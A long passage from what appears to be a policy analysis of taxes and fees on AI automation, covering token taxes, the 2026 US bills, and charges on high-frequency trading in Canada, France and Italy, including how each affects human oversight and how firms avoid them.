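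Banerjee and Wang (2026) accept in *The Reverse Big Push* that layoffs reduce other firms' sales, but they dispute that every firm will automate regardless of what its rivals do. In their model, customers pay more for work by a human team using AI than for mostly automated work. The team's salaries are a fixed cost, while firms pay for AI by use, so a team is worth keeping when sales are strong but not when they are weak.

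In a made-up example, a firm with a team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and spends $40 on salaries. An automated firm keeps 45 cents and pays no salaries. The workers' spending keeps sales at $100 per firm when every firm has a team, but sales fall to $80 per firm when every firm automates.

| Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit if automated |
| --- | --- | --- |
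| $100 (all firms have teams) | $50 | $45 |
| $80 (all firms have automated) | $32 | $36 |

Whichever type is common does better, so both outcomes are stable, although every firm earns more in the first. The tipping point is when about 44% of firms have teams. As with the safe players in the AI race, a campaign or pact that pushes the share past this point could have a lasting effect.

Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay a charge directly to firms that keep their teams. The payments cost the government nothing and fall to zero once every firm has a team again, because teams then earn firms at least as much as they cost. California's electric vehicle rules already do something similar by making carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more.

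Which model fits depends largely on whether customers will pay extra for human involvement. They may well do so for legal advice or architecture, but probably not for routine customer support, where firms are more likely to automate regardless of what their rivals do.

### The effect on oversight

A regulator might introduce the tax to protect human oversight, but it would apply to every task that moves from a worker to AI, whether or not anyone checks the result. The table shows the cost per task at different tax rates. This rough comparison ignores integration costs and assumes that genuine oversight of an automated task costs 0.20.

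| Who does the task | No tax | Tax of 0.30 | Tax of 0.60 | Tax of 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI with genuine oversight | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Unsupervised automation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Unsupervised automation is 0.20 cheaper than supervised automation at every tax rate, so the tax does not narrow the fitness gap between firms that check their AI and firms that don't. Raising the tax can make matters worse by eliminating supervised AI first. At 0.60, supervised AI costs more than a person, but unsupervised AI is still the cheapest option. People are cheaper than both only when the tax is above 0.70.

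The tax keeps people doing more of the tasks, 65% instead of 35% in the seven-firm example. This also preserves the skills reviewers need to catch an AI's mistakes. But the firms decide which tasks to keep, and they keep the ones that are most expensive to automate, which may not be the ones where errors do the most harm. An insurer might automate its denials because that is easy, and leave people to answer complicated billing questions.

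A government could exempt automated tasks that have genuine oversight. At a tax of 0.30, a supervised task would then cost 0.50 and an unsupervised one 0.60, so the supervised task would be cheaper. But a firm could also claim the exemption for a reviewer who approves everything. The evasion condition therefore applies here too, and a tax with an exemption is no easier to enforce than a mandate for human review.

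The tax could still help indirectly by paying for enforcement. Spending part of the revenue on inspectors or on the planted test cases described earlier would improve detection, but any other tax could pay for them too.

### What counts as an automated task

A government can set the rate using only industry-wide figures on wages, workers' spending and how much income displaced workers recover, but to collect the tax it has to know how much each firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a tax authority can find this out, at least approximately. Unlike a rival firm, it can require reports, examine payrolls and audit purchases.

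But they assume that each worker does only one task, so counting lost jobs is the same as counting automated tasks. Real jobs combine many tasks. A claims handler might read a form, check it against a policy, write a letter and take a phone call. If AI takes over everything except the phone call, a tax inspector could count three automated tasks, three-quarters of a job, or nothing, because the handler still works there.

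Older software raises the same difficulty, because spreadsheets and email filters also do work that people used to do, and few governments would want to tax them. A law that covered only AI would give firms a reason to argue that their software is not AI, as Cigna does about its claims system.

The simplest approach is to tax reductions in payroll, which governments already measure. But a firm that shrinks because it lost a customer would pay as if it had automated, and the tax would miss firms that take on more work without hiring anyone. The biggest problem is new firms, because a company that relies on AI from its first day never lays anyone off and so owes nothing.

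In the seven-firm example, an established firm that automates 35 of its 100 tasks pays 10.5 wages in tax and gives up the savings on another 30 tasks. A newcomer that automates 65 tasks avoids both costs. Before any refund, the tax therefore gives the newcomer its entire advantage of 16.5 wages per 100 tasks. Selection would then replace firms that have workers with firms that never had any, which is the opposite of what the tax is for.

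To prevent this, the government could compare each firm with a staffing norm for its industry, such as the number of workers per million dollars of sales, and charge the firm for each worker it is short of the norm. Newcomers would then pay too, but so would firms that need fewer workers because they are well organized. A firm could avoid the tax by hiring low-paid staff with little to do, or by buying the finished work from a contractor, possibly in a country without the tax. The government would also have to fix the norm in advance, because a norm that tracked the industry average would fall as everyone automated.

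Another approach is to count decisions that no person made. This comes closer to measuring oversight, but it gives firms a strong reason to reclassify automated tasks as "AI-assisted". An employee who clicks "approve" on 1,000 cases would turn 1,000 taxable tasks into untaxed human ones. At a tax of 0.30 wages per task, that saves 300 wages for one person's work. Almost any firm would do this, and the tax would then reward the same nominal compliance that is hard to prevent under the mandates for insurers.

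A payroll measure doesn't have this weakness if the aim is only to protect demand. A reviewer who approves everything still earns and spends a salary, so other firms keep their customers, but that reviewer adds no oversight. The tax is therefore much easier to enforce when it is used to protect demand, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas intended, than when it is used to defend human control.

Governments could avoid counting tasks by collecting a tax on AI usage from the companies that sell it. Charges on automated activity are also more practical where computers already record every unit of that activity, as they do with orders on a stock exchange.

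### Arguments for a temporary tax or none

Santens objects to treating automation like pollution. If five people with AI can do the work of twenty, society gets the same output for less effort, and the harm comes from making people's income depend on having a job. On this view, a government should let automation proceed as fast as is safe and share the proceeds. Santens would still tax automation, but to fund a basic income rather than to slow it down.

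A tax that slows automation sacrifices more as AI improves. In the basic model, AI does a task exactly as well as a person, so the tax sacrifices only cost savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more than a person does. Each firm then has an extra reason to automate, because it hopes to take customers from its rivals, so the tax has to be even higher to hold automation at the same level. When all firms automate, their market shares don't change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their welfare measure leaves out what consumers gain from the extra output, which is a large omission if the AI is much more productive.

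Economists who favor taxing automation don't necessarily want the tax to be permanent. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied a tax on robots in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). As Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas summarize it, the optimal tax falls to zero as displaced workers retire and younger ones choose their occupations knowing what robots can do. The tax is meant for people who trained for a job before they could have known that a machine would take it.

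Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise expect their own tax to shrink if retraining helps workers recover more of their income. However, they assume that all firms are alike and all workers are alike, and some workers may find it much harder to recover than others. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) compares two reasons displaced workers might struggle: too many people are looking for work at once, or automation has eroded their skills. Both lead to the same corrective tax if all firms automate at the same rate, but skill erosion causes a larger total loss if the rates differ.

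The tax also loses its purpose if automation becomes easy enough. If the integration cost *k* falls from 1 to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, firms automate every task, though their profits would be highest if they all automated 70%. If *k* falls to 0.3, their profits are highest when they all automate everything, so the tax has nothing left to correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend switching at that point to a basic income funded by a tax on profits. This may be sensible economics, but it would end the tax just when firms had delegated every task to AI.

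A charge meant to protect oversight would instead need to be based on the expected damage from decisions that nobody checked. There would be no reason to phase it out when a generation of workers retires, because an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim harms the patient even if its former claims handlers have found other careers.

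## A tax on AI usage collected where the AI is sold

Inspectors would struggle to count automated tasks, but AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a *token tax*, a percentage surcharge on what a customer pays to use a model. If the tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company owes the government 10 cents. The revenue goes to the customer's country, wherever the model runs, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Only AI companies with revenue above some threshold would pay.

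The tax is mainly meant to protect public finances. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, so widespread job losses would reduce it just when more people needed support. Irwin and colleagues also worry that citizens could lose influence, as in some oil-rich countries whose governments don't depend on their people's work. However, a government that relied on revenue from taxing AI would be in much the same position, and would gain whenever firms delegated more. To address this, they propose passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to look after workers.

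### The three audit stages

The proposal relies on cloud companies, whose data centers run most commercial models, to record the tokens, work out the tax and report it to the government. Some AI companies own their data centers and would have to do this themselves, with no independent check.

An AI company could cheat on the tax in several ways. It can split the same text into tokens in more than one way, so it could report a low count to the government and a high one to customers. Many models also produce reasoning before they answer, which neither the customer nor an auditor sees. And a company can secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of auditing, each of which applies only if the one before it fails.

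The process starts with a *black-box* check, in which the auditor compares the reported tokens with the cloud company's logs without looking inside the model. Irwin and colleagues suggest researching several tools for this. Watermarks, hidden patterns in the text, might show which model wrote it and how many tokens the model used. Statistical methods might estimate the amount of hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. Secure areas of a chip might confirm the count while the model runs.

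If that fails, the government charges a *norm-based rate*, a standard amount for each use of a given type of model, based on average usage. The idea comes from Norway, which has used norms against tax evasion. The auditor then needs to know only which model ran and how often. Norms would vary by language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. But actual usage can be far from the average, since one user may ask for a recipe while another has an AI agent write software all night. A company whose customers use ten times the norm could report the norm and pay a tenth of what it owes.

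The last resort is a *white-box* audit, in which the company has to show outside auditors how its model generated the text. This can settle the count, but it exposes trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues concede that only this stage would work today, because the other two are unsolved research problems.

Much of this is unnecessary if the tax really is a percentage of the bill. An inspector can add up a company's invoices without knowing how many tokens they cover, as with a sales tax. Token counts matter mainly when the AI has no separate price, or when the tax is a fixed amount per token.

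### Other robot taxes and the main objections

Irwin and colleagues compare the token tax with six other ways to tax automation. The ratings are their own judgments, not measurements.

| Tax | Based on usage | Ease of auditing | Risk to innovation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporation tax | No | High | High |
| Levy on automation | Yes | Low | Medium |
| Ending tax deductions for automation | Yes | Low | Medium |
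| Payroll tax reform | No | High | Medium |
| Capital gains or wealth tax | No | Medium | Medium |
| Tax on computation | Yes | High | High |
| Token tax | Yes | High | Low |

The high rating for auditing the token tax is hard to reconcile with the admission that two of its three audit stages don't work yet. A usage tax does have one clear advantage over a tax on profits, because it also collects money from unprofitable companies. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit.

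The closest alternative is a tax on computation, measured in *FLOPs* (basic arithmetic operations). Irwin and colleagues accept that it may be easier to audit, but they argue that it is a worse measure of the work AI replaces. If engineers halve the computation needed to write 1,000 tokens, the tax on computation halves, although those tokens replace as much human work as before. They say the token tax would stay the same, which is true of a fixed charge per token but not of the percentage surcharge they propose. If competition leads sellers to pass the savings on to customers, the price and the surcharge both fall.

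They also answer several objections to taxing AI usage at all:

- **Innovation.** High taxes can drive innovative companies abroad. Irwin and colleagues would exempt small firms and phase the tax in only once AI profits reach "transformative levels".
- **Cheap AI.** When a technology gets cheaper, people find more uses for it, and a tax would suppress some of them. They would again delay the tax, and they consider the economic risks of AI more important than lower prices.
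- **Retaliation.** The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. A group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.
- **Bureaucracy.** Audits and norms would be expensive, but they expect the cost to be small compared with the revenue that governments would otherwise lose.

Delaying the tax is reasonable if the aim is revenue, since there is little to collect until AI is very profitable. It makes less sense if the aim is to protect oversight, because by then firms that kept people in charge may have lost most of their customers.

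### The business exemption

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. They take this from Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026), which proposes taxing consumer chatbots but not the AI used in manufacturing or research. A tax on sales between businesses accumulates at each step of a supply chain. Korinek and Lockwood also want to avoid discouraging companies from using AI in production.

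Exempting business purchases is a standard principle of tax design, but it means the tax wouldn't affect a firm's choice between an employee and an AI. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would pay no tax on it, and would keep its full advantage over a rival that hadn't replaced them. A person who asked a chatbot to check a contract would pay the surcharge, while a law firm using the same model wouldn't. The exemption also undermines one of Irwin and colleagues' arguments for taxing AI, that companies now have a tax incentive to choose AI over human workers.

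Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California in 2026, proposed the reverse. His campaign said his token tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A tax like this would at least apply to the firms that decide whether to delegate work to AI.

### A 10% surcharge and the wage gap

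Even without the exemption, a 10% surcharge would rarely change a firm's decision. It matters only if the AI costs at least 91% (1 / 1.1) as much as the employee before tax, because below that the AI is still cheaper after tax.

Suppose a claims handler costs $30 an hour and handles six claims an hour, which comes to $5 per claim. Suppose also that an AI system uses 50,000 tokens per claim. Token prices vary widely between models, so the table includes several hypothetical prices.

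| Price per million tokens | AI cost per claim | With 10% surcharge | Surcharge needed to reach $5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $0.05 | $0.055 | 9,900% |
| $10 | $0.50 | $0.55 | 900% |
| $50 | $2.50 | $2.75 | 100% |
| $95 | $4.75 | $5.23 | 5% |

At $10 per million tokens, the surcharge adds 5 cents to the cost of a claim, but the AI is $4.50 cheaper than the employee. If the price drops to $1, the surcharge drops to half a cent while the wage stays the same. A percentage tax therefore shrinks as AI gets cheaper, even though cheaper AI gives firms more reason to delegate.

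A fixed charge per token wouldn't shrink in this way, but its effect depends heavily on the rate. Steyer proposed "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data, without saying what fraction. If the unit is a token and tokens cost $10 per million, a tax of a thousandth of a cent would double the price. A tax of a hundredth of a cent would add $5 per claim and make the AI more expensive than the employee.

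Like the tax on automated tasks, neither kind of token tax makes supervised AI cheaper relative to unsupervised AI, and a token tax can even make supervised AI slightly more expensive. If a reviewer needs the AI to write out its reasons, and this takes another 20,000 tokens at $10 per million, a 10% surcharge adds 2 cents to the cost of the supervised claim. The effect is small at this rate, but it favors unsupervised AI, as in the arithmetic market.

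### Evasion and what it takes to detect it

A company can avoid the tax by running its own copy of an *open-weight model*, one whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behavior. No one sells the tokens, so there is no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their audits. But under their business exemption, a firm that runs a model for its own staff should owe nothing anyway. Self-hosting would be a much bigger problem for a tax on business use, such as Steyer's.

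The best open-weight models in late 2026 are only some months behind the best closed ones. That lag matters for the hardest work, but probably not for comparing a claim with a written policy. Cost is a bigger obstacle to self-hosting. A firm that spends $1 million a year on tokens would avoid $100,000 in tax at a rate of 10%, which may not pay for the engineers and computers needed to run its own model. At 900%, the rate that would make the AI as expensive as the claims handler, it would avoid $9 million. A tax high enough to protect the claims handler's job would therefore give many more firms a reason to host their own models.

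How AI use can be detected depends on who owns the computers. If the firm rents them, the cloud company can see how much computation it uses, and large cloud companies already record whether a customer is training a model or running one. If the firm owns its computers, the government would need a register of advanced chips and a way to verify, from the chips themselves, how they have been used. Irwin and colleagues recommend research on both. A small model on an ordinary office computer would probably escape even these checks.

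A bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US House in August 2026 would instead tax a company that deploys an open-weight model and uses it to reduce workforce costs, according to his press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). An inspector would then have to find the model and show what the company used it for. A new firm that never employed claims handlers could argue that it had no workforce costs to reduce, which is the same loophole as in a tax on layoffs.

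Misreporting is easier to catch if the tax is a percentage of the bill. The government can compare the AI company's tax return with its customers' invoices, which business customers have to keep for their own taxes. With a fixed charge per token, the government would need reliable logs from an independent cloud company or a white-box audit.

Companies can also hide the price of AI in a bundle. Suppose a software company charges $30 a month for a word processor with an AI assistant and declares that $29 of this is for the word processor. To challenge that figure, an inspector needs to know how many tokens the assistant used and what they would have cost if sold separately.

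Casar's bill has a rule that could deal with this. An AI company would owe either a tax on the fair market value of the tokens it processes, starting at 2%, or a tax on its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies, starting at 3%, whichever is larger, according to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. A company that sells tokens at their market value would pay the revenue tax. The token tax would be larger only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, for instance because the company gave them away or hid their price in a bundle. The bill would therefore work mostly as a tax on revenue, with the token tax as a safeguard.

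Buying AI from abroad is less of a problem in principle, because the tax depends on where the customer is, not where the servers are. But the government would have to detect the sale, for instance through billing addresses or card payments, and make the foreign seller pay.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026, no one had formally introduced a bill in Congress to tax AI, Bloomberg Government reported. By the end of September there were several, though not all of them would tax usage.

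Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would spend the revenue on creating jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Its rates start at 2% and 3% when unemployment is 5% or less, and increase as unemployment rises (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Casar says the tax would also save jobs by helping to offset the tax advantage of automation. At the starting rates, it would do little to close the wage gap, since a 3% tax on the 50 cents in the claims example is 1.5 cents.

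In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, which would tax AI usage, measured by the data the AI generates, as well as digital advertising and AI companies' "excess profits". The money would pay for job programs and higher unemployment benefits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The presidents of two large unions, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, endorsed the bill in Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

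Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, criticizes the bill for defining a unit of computational processing as 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes hold about 10,000 characters of English text, while a short video can be 10 megabytes, or 1,000 units. An AI that refuses an insurance claim in a 100-character sentence generates a hundredth of a unit. If the tax counts only generated data, it would fall heavily on video and hardly at all on delegated decisions.

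Other proposals would tax data centers, as Leddy describes in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge them for electricity, and Senator Ron Wyden would tax their operators' gross receipts.

| Proposal | Charge | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steyer, California | A fraction of a cent per unit of data | A campaign proposal with no stated rate |
| Casar, US House | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Referred to two committees, with no recorded vote as of August 2026 |
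| Salinas, US House | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centers above 1 megawatt | Introduced in August 2026 |
| Wyden, US Senate | Gross receipts of data center operators | Draft in August 2026, further proposals in October |
| Kelly, US Senate | Generated data, advertising revenue and excess profits | Introduced in September 2026 without co-sponsors |

The bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027, although their sponsors could reintroduce them. In 2024, Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called for a tax on AI but admitted that he didn't know how to design one.

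Some people in the industry support the idea. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a token tax, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% token tax. The idea also faces organized opposition. In July 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for US states, adopted a model law that would stop states from taxing AI less favorably, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025).

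The economists Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, whose views Leddy summarizes, warn that a tax on AI would slow its adoption but might not raise enough money to address the national debt. Someone who wants to keep people in charge may favor the tax because it slows adoption. The economist Simon Johnson calls a tax on computation "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", in a remark quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes.

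Unions can also seek charges on AI through their contracts. In June 2026, members of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA ratified a four-year agreement with film and television producers, with 91.42% of votes in favor. *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), from the union's magazine, lists "more AI protections" among the gains. It is unclear whether these protections include a fee for using a *synthetic performer*, an AI-generated character, in place of an actor.

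Unlike a 10% surcharge, a fee of this kind could eliminate a producer's wage savings from using a synthetic performer, if it equaled the actor's pay. It would be fairly easy to enforce for leading roles, which everyone can see, but harder for extras in a crowd. It would also bind only producers covered by the contract. Others could use synthetic performers without paying the fee, just as other airlines could fly the 737 with two people while United's contract required three.

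## Fees and taxes on automated trading

Token taxes are still proposals, but Canada, France and Italy introduced charges on automated trading in 2012 and 2013, and economists have measured many of the effects. In *high-frequency trading*, computer programs place, change and cancel orders on an exchange within microseconds, without a person approving each one. When news arrives, anyone who has offered to trade at a stated price has to update it before a faster trader accepts the old one, and people are far too slow to do this.

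In Europe, high-frequency trading made up more than a third of share trading and more than 80% of orders, according to Givry (2015). Many high-frequency trading programs are *market makers*, which offer to buy and sell the same share at the same time. They earn the *spread*, the gap between the two prices, so a wider spread makes trading more expensive for everyone else.

| Charge | Rate | What it applies to | Main exemptions |
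| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, message fee (2012) | About $0.00022 per message in the first month | Every order, change, cancellation and trade, with no threshold | Official market makers get a discount, but only on a separate fee per trade |
| France, levy on cancelled orders (2012) | 0.01% of the value above the threshold | High-frequency orders, if a firm changes or cancels more than 80% of them in a day | Market making, order-routing software |
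| France, transaction tax (2012) | 0.2% at first, 0.4% since April 2025 | Purchases of shares in French companies worth over €1 billion | Market making, shares resold the same day, most derivatives |
| Italy, high-frequency levy (2013) | 0.02% of the order's value | Orders changed or cancelled within half a second, above a ratio of 60% per security | Market makers, pension funds |

### Canada's fee per message

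The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC) used to charge traders only for their trading volume. On April 1, 2012 it began charging for messages too, because processing them accounts for much of the cost of monitoring the market. *HFT Impact Assessed* (Flanagan, 2013) describes an IIROC study in which 11% of traders sent 94% of the order messages but accounted for only 22% of the shares traded.

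Each month the regulator divides the cost of its surveillance computers among firms in proportion to the messages they sent, so the price per message varies (IIROC, 2021). If every firm sends 30% fewer messages, the price of each one rises by 43% and nobody's bill changes. A firm saves money only by cutting its messages by a larger percentage than its rivals do.

Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, studied the change using Toronto Stock Exchange data that identified each trader by a code. They picked out the 94 of 3,516 codes that ranked in the top 5% in February 2012 for both messages sent and messages per trade. They then compared March with April for the shares of 248 companies.

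Messages from these 94 traders fell by about 31%, and their share of all messages fell from 84.4% to 79.5%. After adjusting for market volatility and differences between companies, the number of messages still fell by 29%, but the traders' share fell by only 1.6 percentage points. A comparison of two months can pick up other changes from the same period, but message traffic in the United States did not drop similarly.

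This is a large response to a tiny fee. The average trader in the group sent 250,000 messages and made about 5,000 trades a day, so its message fees came to $55 a day, or about 1 cent per trade. By comparison, the exchange paid traders a rebate of more than 60 cents when someone accepted a typical offer of 200 shares. Malinova and colleagues think uncertainty explains much of the response. Traders didn't know April's fee per message until May, and they could expect a high one if other heavy users withdrew. A fee of the same size, known in advance, might have had much less effect.

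### Who paid for it

Malinova and colleagues cite a bank's estimate that electronic traders' share of the regulator's surveillance charges rose from about 80% to over 95% under the new fee system. The regulator, IIROC, expected about 85% of firms to pay less.

But the market makers passed on the cost. They updated their offers less often to save on messages, which left outdated offers open for longer, and they widened the spread to cover the risk. Spreads rose by 9% in the 2013 paper. The regulator did not intend to make prices worse, but reducing messages had that effect, just as using fewer tokens made arithmetic worse in the simulated market.

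It is less clear whether small investors paid more. The 2013 paper found no significant change in the spreads they paid, although they earned less on their own standing offers. A revised version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that spreads rose 13% across the market and 9% for small investors. Large investors who wanted to trade immediately paid almost 29% more to do so.

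Some of the largest investors gained after the fee. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) followed about 1.2 million large trades between January 2012 and June 2013. High-frequency traders can often tell when someone is buying a lot of a share, and they change their offers before the buyer has finished. After the fee, high-frequency traders sent about 20% fewer messages, and large orders moved the price against the investor by about 15% less. But the wider spread added about 0.03% to the cost of each trade. Overall, trades above roughly $2 million became cheaper and smaller ones more expensive. Investors with the best record of picking shares gained the most.

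The fee moved money among investors. Wider spreads should also have made it easier for slower market makers to make a profit, since customers were paying more. But every trader faced a greater risk from outdated offers after the fee, and that risk would have been higher for a human trader than for a program.

### A discount for watching the market

Canada also had a fee discount that paid for human attention. Since 2004, official market makers had received 70% off the fee per trade in return for keeping offers open in their assigned shares and reporting suspicious orders to the regulator. The arrangement dated from a time when a person handled the orders and could notice something odd.

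IIROC's successor, the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), reviewed the discount in its *Proposed Integrated Fee Model* (2024). CIRO had "very little demonstrable evidence" that market makers still reported suspicious trading. Many had automated their work, and CIRO expected firms with fewer people handling orders to be less able to spot problems. Fifteen firms were eligible, a few of them received most of the money, and everyone else paid over a tenth of a cent more per trade to fund the discount. CIRO proposed abolishing it, and the new fee system took effect in April 2025 (CIRO, *Integrated Fee Model*, 2025).

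A firm could comply in name without deceiving anyone. To qualify, it needed a duty to report and an exchange with suitable written procedures, and it could keep both after the people had left. The regulator could have counted the reports it received each year and stopped paying firms that sent none. This test would have been crude, since some firms may have had nothing to report, but it would have raised the question long before 2024.

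### A French levy that raised nothing

France's levy on cancelled orders targeted high-frequency trading. Suppose a firm sends €100 million of high-frequency orders in a day and cancels €95 million. The first €80 million of cancellations is untaxed, so the firm owes 0.01% of the remaining €15 million, or €1,500. If it cancels €79 million, it owes nothing.

The levy has raised no money, according to a parliamentary report by Naegelen (2023), *visant à élargir l'assiette de la taxe sur les transactions financières*. That alone doesn't prove failure, because a tax that stopped the activity completely would raise nothing either. But the report gives several reasons to think that the activity continued:

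- **The threshold is high.** A trader can order 100,000 shares, cancel three-quarters of the order a tenth of a second later, and stay below 80%.
- **Market making is exempt**, and it makes up most high-frequency trading.
- **The levy covers only firms that operate in France**, so a firm can avoid it by trading from abroad. The report considers this the most important reason.

Firms can also avoid the definition of high-frequency trading, which covers successive orders less than half a second apart. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, they can space their operations just over half a second apart or keep their cancellations under 80%. The amendment includes no figures on how many firms do this.

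Inspections and fines can make disguised delegation more expensive, but they can't deter this kind of avoidance. A firm that cancels 79% of its orders breaks no rule, and its only expense is adjusting its program.

The government could lower the threshold by decree, but not below two-thirds, according to the law as reproduced by French Business Law. At two-thirds, the trader in the example would owe tax for cancelling 75% of orders, but could avoid it by cancelling 66%. A charge on every cancelled order, like Canada's fee on every message, has no threshold for traders to stay under.

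### The French tax on share purchases

France's wider transaction tax raised almost €1.9 billion in 2022, but it hardly affects automated traders. Capelle-Blancard (2024) points out in *La taxation des transactions financières* that it applies only to changes of ownership recorded once a day, so it isn't really a tax on transactions. At the current rate, someone who buys €10,000 of shares and keeps them pays €40, while a program that buys and sells €10 million of the same shares and owns none by the evening pays nothing.

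Naegelen estimates that 80% to 90% of transactions escape the tax. Similarly, according to an amendment to the 2026 budget in the Assemblée nationale, €600 billion is taxed out of more than €4 trillion traded in Paris. Parliament voted to include same-day trades from 2018 but repealed the change before it took effect, partly because of technical difficulties and negotiations over a European tax. During the 2026 budget debate, deputies again proposed taxing same-day trades, this time explicitly to curb high-frequency trading (Assemblée nationale).

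The French tax was easy to study because it covers only some of the shares on the same exchange. ECB (2013) compared taxed French shares with similar Dutch ones and found no significant lasting effect on spreads or volatility, most likely because market makers were exempt. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found no support for the idea that a tax would improve the market by changing who trades. Ownership did shift from short-term to long-term investors, as expected when each purchase costs more, but long-term investors can also use programs to decide what to buy.

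Studies disagree about how much trading the tax prevented. *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025), by the French financial industry's association, AMAFI, reports that earlier studies, including Colliard and Hoffmann's, found a lasting drop of around 10%. *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) found that traders had reacted before the tax began, and it found only weak evidence of a lasting drop after accounting for such short-run effects. If investors bought early to avoid the tax, simply comparing the months before and after would exaggerate its effect.

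AMAFI also studied the tax's increase from 0.3% to 0.4% in April 2025. Trading in taxed French shares fell below its level at the start of the year, while trading in smaller, untaxed French shares and in large companies elsewhere in Europe stayed above it. Spreads widened briefly, then returned to normal. The increase almost coincided with the market turmoil over new US tariffs, and AMAFI, which lobbies for the industry, accepts that the tax may not be the only cause.

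The cost fell largely on investors, since the financial firms that owe the tax often pass it on to their clients. The tax is poorly suited to making automated trading less competitive, because it charges people and programs that hold shares overnight and exempts the fastest programs.

### Italy's half-second rule

Italy's levy is twice as high as France's and has a lower threshold. According to Markets Media's *Volumes Predicted to Plummet as FTT Takes Hold in Europe*, the levy applies when a trader changes or cancels an order within half a second and the ratio of such orders to completed ones exceeds 60%. Italy calculates the ratio separately for each security, so a firm can't offset heavy cancelling in one share with ordinary trading in another.

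A program can still avoid the levy by waiting slightly more than half a second before it cancels an offer. Waiting is risky because a faster trader may accept the offer in the meantime. Market makers would face the most risk because they always have offers open, but they are exempt, so the levy falls on the traders who can wait with the least risk.

The levy's effect is hard to isolate. By April 2012, the Italian exchange had begun to penalize members that sent more than 100 orders per trade. The levy arrived in 2013 together with a tax on share purchases, and a tax on derivatives followed the same year. Italy's taxes on financial transactions raise about €500 million a year in total, but that total doesn't separate out the revenue from high-frequency trading.

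### Derivatives and other trading venues

A trader can sometimes avoid a tax on shares by using a derivative, a contract whose value follows the share price. France's tax excludes derivatives unless they lead to a change of ownership, yet Naegelen reports no shift toward untaxed investments after 2012. Perhaps the 0.2% tax was too small to justify the trouble. Italy taxes derivatives on shares in fixed amounts that depend on the size of the contract, which creates new thresholds where the tax jumps.

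Italy also taxes shares bought on a regulated exchange at a lower rate (0.1%) than shares bought privately (0.2%). In 2022, trading platforms handled 85% of the value traded in Italian shares but only 56% in France, where the rate is the same wherever shares are bought. The two markets differ in other ways, but the figures fit the idea that a small tax difference can influence where people trade.

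How easily traders can avoid a charge depends on what the law attaches it to. France's levy on cancelled orders applies to the trading firm, which can move. Its transaction tax depends on which company's shares are traded, so a buyer in London or New York owes it too. Canada's fee covered every Canadian exchange, so traders couldn't avoid it by switching between them.

### Did people come back?

None of these studies found that a charge brought human traders back. In Toronto, the automated traders' share of messages fell, but the other traders included slower programs, so the human share did not necessarily rise. By 2024, CIRO was describing even official market making as largely automated.

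A charge on messages mostly gives an advantage to programs that send fewer messages. Only a charge on automation itself would favor people. If a human trader costs $500 a day and makes 500 trades, each trade costs $1. Canada's fee added about 1 cent per trade for the busiest programs, which sent around 50 messages per trade. The fee would have to be about 90 times as high to add $1. Even then, a program could cut its messages from 50 per trade to 5, which would reduce its fee to 10 cents per trade.

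The comparison may be too pessimistic about AI in ordinary firms. A trader who is a thousandth of a second late loses the trade, whereas an insurer that takes five more minutes over a claim loses very little. Automated traders also already dominated the exchanges in 2012, but people still do the work in many firms, so a charge would only have to keep them there.

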